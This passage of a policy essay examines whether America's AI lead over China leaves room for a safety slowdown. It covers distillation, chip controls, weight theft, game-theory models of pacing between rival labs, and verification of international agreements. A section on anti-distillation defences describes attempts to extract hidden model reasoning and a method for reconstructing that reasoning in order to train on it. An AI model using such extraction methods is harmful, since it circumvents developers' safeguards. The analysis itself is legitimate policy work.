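|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | None | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 3.25 months | 4.9 months | 9.75 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 9.75 months | 1.6 months | 3.25 months |

On these assumptions, American companies could give up 13 months of progress, twice their apparent lead, before China caught up. That would barely cover the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". Preventing distillation would lengthen their lead at every stage, but it would not raise the 13-month limit, because a rival that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Chip controls could raise it, since each halving of China's compute would add 3.25 months. If distillation instead let China recover a fixed 6.5 months however small the gap, China would catch up after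 American companies had given up only 6.5 months.

The table also describes a single cut. If American companies froze their compute while China's kept growing, their lead would go on shrinking.

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. He thinks the real American advantage is compute, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could speed up again quickly if it had to. One objection he considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Parrack uses a figure of nine to one for the American advantage in compute. If the largest American company controlled a fifth of American compute, its advantage over a single Chinese project with all of China's chips would be only 1.8 to one.

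How much of their lead the companies would lose also depends on what they slowed down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government define when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Companies that passed this threshold would have incentives to move resources from their riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would preserve more of the lead than a general limit on compute, provided the government could identify the riskiest research.

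Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, believes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years rather than one or two. That is far longer than any lead in the table, so he thinks the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. He and Amodei agree that the lead limits what the United States can do alone, and disagree mainly about how much time safety requires.

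### Theft, innovation and hidden progress

Theft could undo either plan. A spy who copied the weights of an unreleased model would immediately erase its lead over Chinese models, although China would still have fewer chips to run it on. Longer release delays would make theft a greater threat, because spies would have six more months to steal each model before its release, and the model might be up to 15 months ahead of anything in China. Better security is therefore more important in a slowdown than in a race.

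Chinese companies might also need American work less than IFP assumes. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes in its own architecture, according to Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026). Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there.

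ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies find better methods faster than American ones do, since American companies have more chips and can try more ideas. American companies can also adopt what the Chinese discover. This argument is persuasive about the past, but in a slowdown American companies would run fewer experiments, and a Chinese advance they would once have matched quickly could matter more.

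Both plans also rely on knowing the size of the lead. Chinese companies have tended to release models soon after training them, but they could start to keep their best ones secret, as Alibaba recently did with a stronger version of its flagship. They might also have more smuggled chips than anyone has counted. If their compute were twice the estimate, the lead from compute alone would be 9.75 months and not 13. An American government that planned to slow down until its lead was about three months could find that it had none. (Qian's doubt that any lead would feel large enough is a separate obstacle, since it would remain even if everyone agreed on the number.)

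### What happened when American companies blocked distillation

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to restrict distillation much more effectively, an early test of how much China depends on it. Both companies hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says testers acting as attackers used to recover hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

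Neither figure measures the harm to Chinese models. Reuters reports that by September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. If the cut applied to the number of exchanges, a 90 percent reduction would still leave about 20 million, more than the 16 million in all the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave about two million. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructed reasoning.

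Defences against copying are weakest in coding. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and the actions Claude takes, even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can learn from those actions, then improve its own model by having it write programs and testing whether they work. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is also where China has copied most and come closest to the American leaders. The same skill helps a model break into computers or build its successor.

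Even so, some Chinese companies appear to be slowing down. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defences against distillation were part of the reason it was delayed, and that new American restrictions on compute could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model.

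Another unnamed source told Reuters that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, which had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If that is true, blocking distillation works only when every leading company does it. Otherwise, Anthropic would bear the cost of protecting Claude, and Moonshot could still learn from a rival's model that was nearly as good.

Moonshot is also vulnerable to the 19 November rule on foreign data centres, because it rents much of its compute abroad. It has released a major model about every six months. One source expected this to stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost its overseas compute entirely, and thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, though they may not be able to help much. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with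 China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis, used by Anthropic, in which Huawei provides 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

These reports support the claim that China depends on American models and chips, but the evidence that each company had trouble with distillation comes from one unnamed person per company. Large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5, at about three trillion parameters, is four times the size of GLM-5.4. Companies that already provide the restricted computing services have 90 days to obtain licences, so much of the rule's effect should come after mid-February 2027. A better test would compare mathematics with coding. If hidden reasoning is holding Chinese models back, they should fall further behind in mathematics, where the reasoning is most of what a copier wants.

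The United States may not be free to keep tightening its restrictions. NDTV points out that China could respond by limiting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components.

### When two rivals both hold back

Slowing down would be easier if rivals did the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does. But whenever the better system is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

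Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep to the pace of safety research, and that both discount future profits by 15 percent a year. Pacing forever is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times a firm's current annual profit. If racing carries a 2 percent yearly risk of disaster, racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.02), or about 14 times current profit, so both firms prefer to race. If the yearly risk is 8 percent, racing is worth about 7.7 times current profit, and both would be better off pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the yearly risk is 5 percent, which equals the growth that firms give up by slowing down.

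A firm might still be tempted to race while its rival paced. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When the risk is intermediate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, pacing can last but all-out racing cannot. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

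Under this form of pacing, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader waits for its rival or for safety research. This is harmless in the model because only the better system creates any danger. In practice, the United States would have to let China catch up, which Amodei rules out. The result is more encouraging for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already close to each other.

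The New Indian Express describes a similar pattern in a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, where in some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more costly, and cutting its supply of chips does not end it. Chip controls could still slow a laggard that had every intention of racing, so they may give the leader more time even if they change nobody's mind. (A longer lead has its own danger if it makes a capable laggard desperate.)

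Secrecy makes it harder to sustain an understanding between companies to slow down, because a company that breaks it can build a lead while its new systems are hidden, before rivals notice and speed up too. That head start might now be about two months, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of how long American companies hold their models before release. An extra six months of testing would raise it to about eight months. The release delays that protect the American lead over China could therefore make American companies trust one another less, unless someone inside each company can report on its unreleased models.

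In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield named five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They lose little if they cooperate and others do not.
- They gain little by taking advantage of others' restraint.
- They lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

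The break-ins of 2026 strengthened the last condition by showing what careless development could lead to. A long American lead helps with the third, because a leader let down by its rivals still has time to recover. The fourth looks weakest, at least between the two governments. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to exploit a rival's pause, and to expect the rival to exploit theirs.

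### Whom the current arrangements bind

By early December 2026, companies and governments had taken several steps towards coordination. Only the last two steps in the table, both taken by Anthropic, directly slowed any development.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | More than 1,300 people, who cannot commit their employers | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, which has begun, and OpenAI, which has promised to do the same | Nothing directly |
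| White House Accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nothing |
| US–China incident hotline and dialogue, September | The two governments | Nothing |
| 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | Its use of new models to build later ones |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks, November | Anthropic | Its next frontier model |

Employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. The letter shows that many people inside the companies would accept a slower pace if others did too, but it does not bind anyone, including trailing developers.

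Embedded evaluators could do more, because they address the secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh identify. If evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI could confirm that neither was secretly racing, each would have less reason to race secretly itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI made its promise soon after Amodei's essay. Chinese companies have made no such promise, so evaluators cannot yet reassure DeepSeek and American companies about each other.

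The White House Accord covers more companies, including Meta and xAI, two trailing developers with poor safety grades. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its outside audits could still improve safety practices at those two companies if the auditors find problems and publish them. Adding a shared standard for preventing distillation would also help, since Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models.

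In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. This wait would shrink the leaders' advantage less than it may seem, because researchers could keep using older models. Their AI assistants would always be two or three months behind the best available, but the gap would not grow with each new model. An American law would apply to trailing American developers as well as to the leaders, but not to Z.ai or Moonshot.

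A slowdown that includes Chinese developers would require their government's cooperation. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could help stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds, and the political mood does not yet favour such a limit. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

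The two countries have agreed on narrow points before. The Korea Times notes that in November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But they gave up little by making that promise and would give up a great deal by limiting progress, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors would struggle to provide it, because training and ordinary use look much alike from outside. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

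Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the security company Gladstone AI, also say that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not exist. They call a treaty a non-starter in their interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect that an AI accident with many deaths will eventually push the US and Chinese presidents into an emergency deal, and that the deal will fail unless someone has already developed ways to verify compliance. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare these methods now. This would be worthwhile even if neither government wanted to slow down yet, because developing the methods would not commit either government to using them.

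No criminal or terrorist group takes part in any of these arrangements, but a slowdown could still delay the capabilities such groups get. If IFP's figures are right and distillation continues, giving up 6.5 months of American progress would delay equally capable Chinese models, and free downloads of them, by about 3.25 months. Preventing distillation completely would have a larger effect, doubling China's lag from 6.5 to 13 months. Hospitals and software suppliers would then have twice as long to prepare for each new capability. Neither measure would recall GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights are already public.
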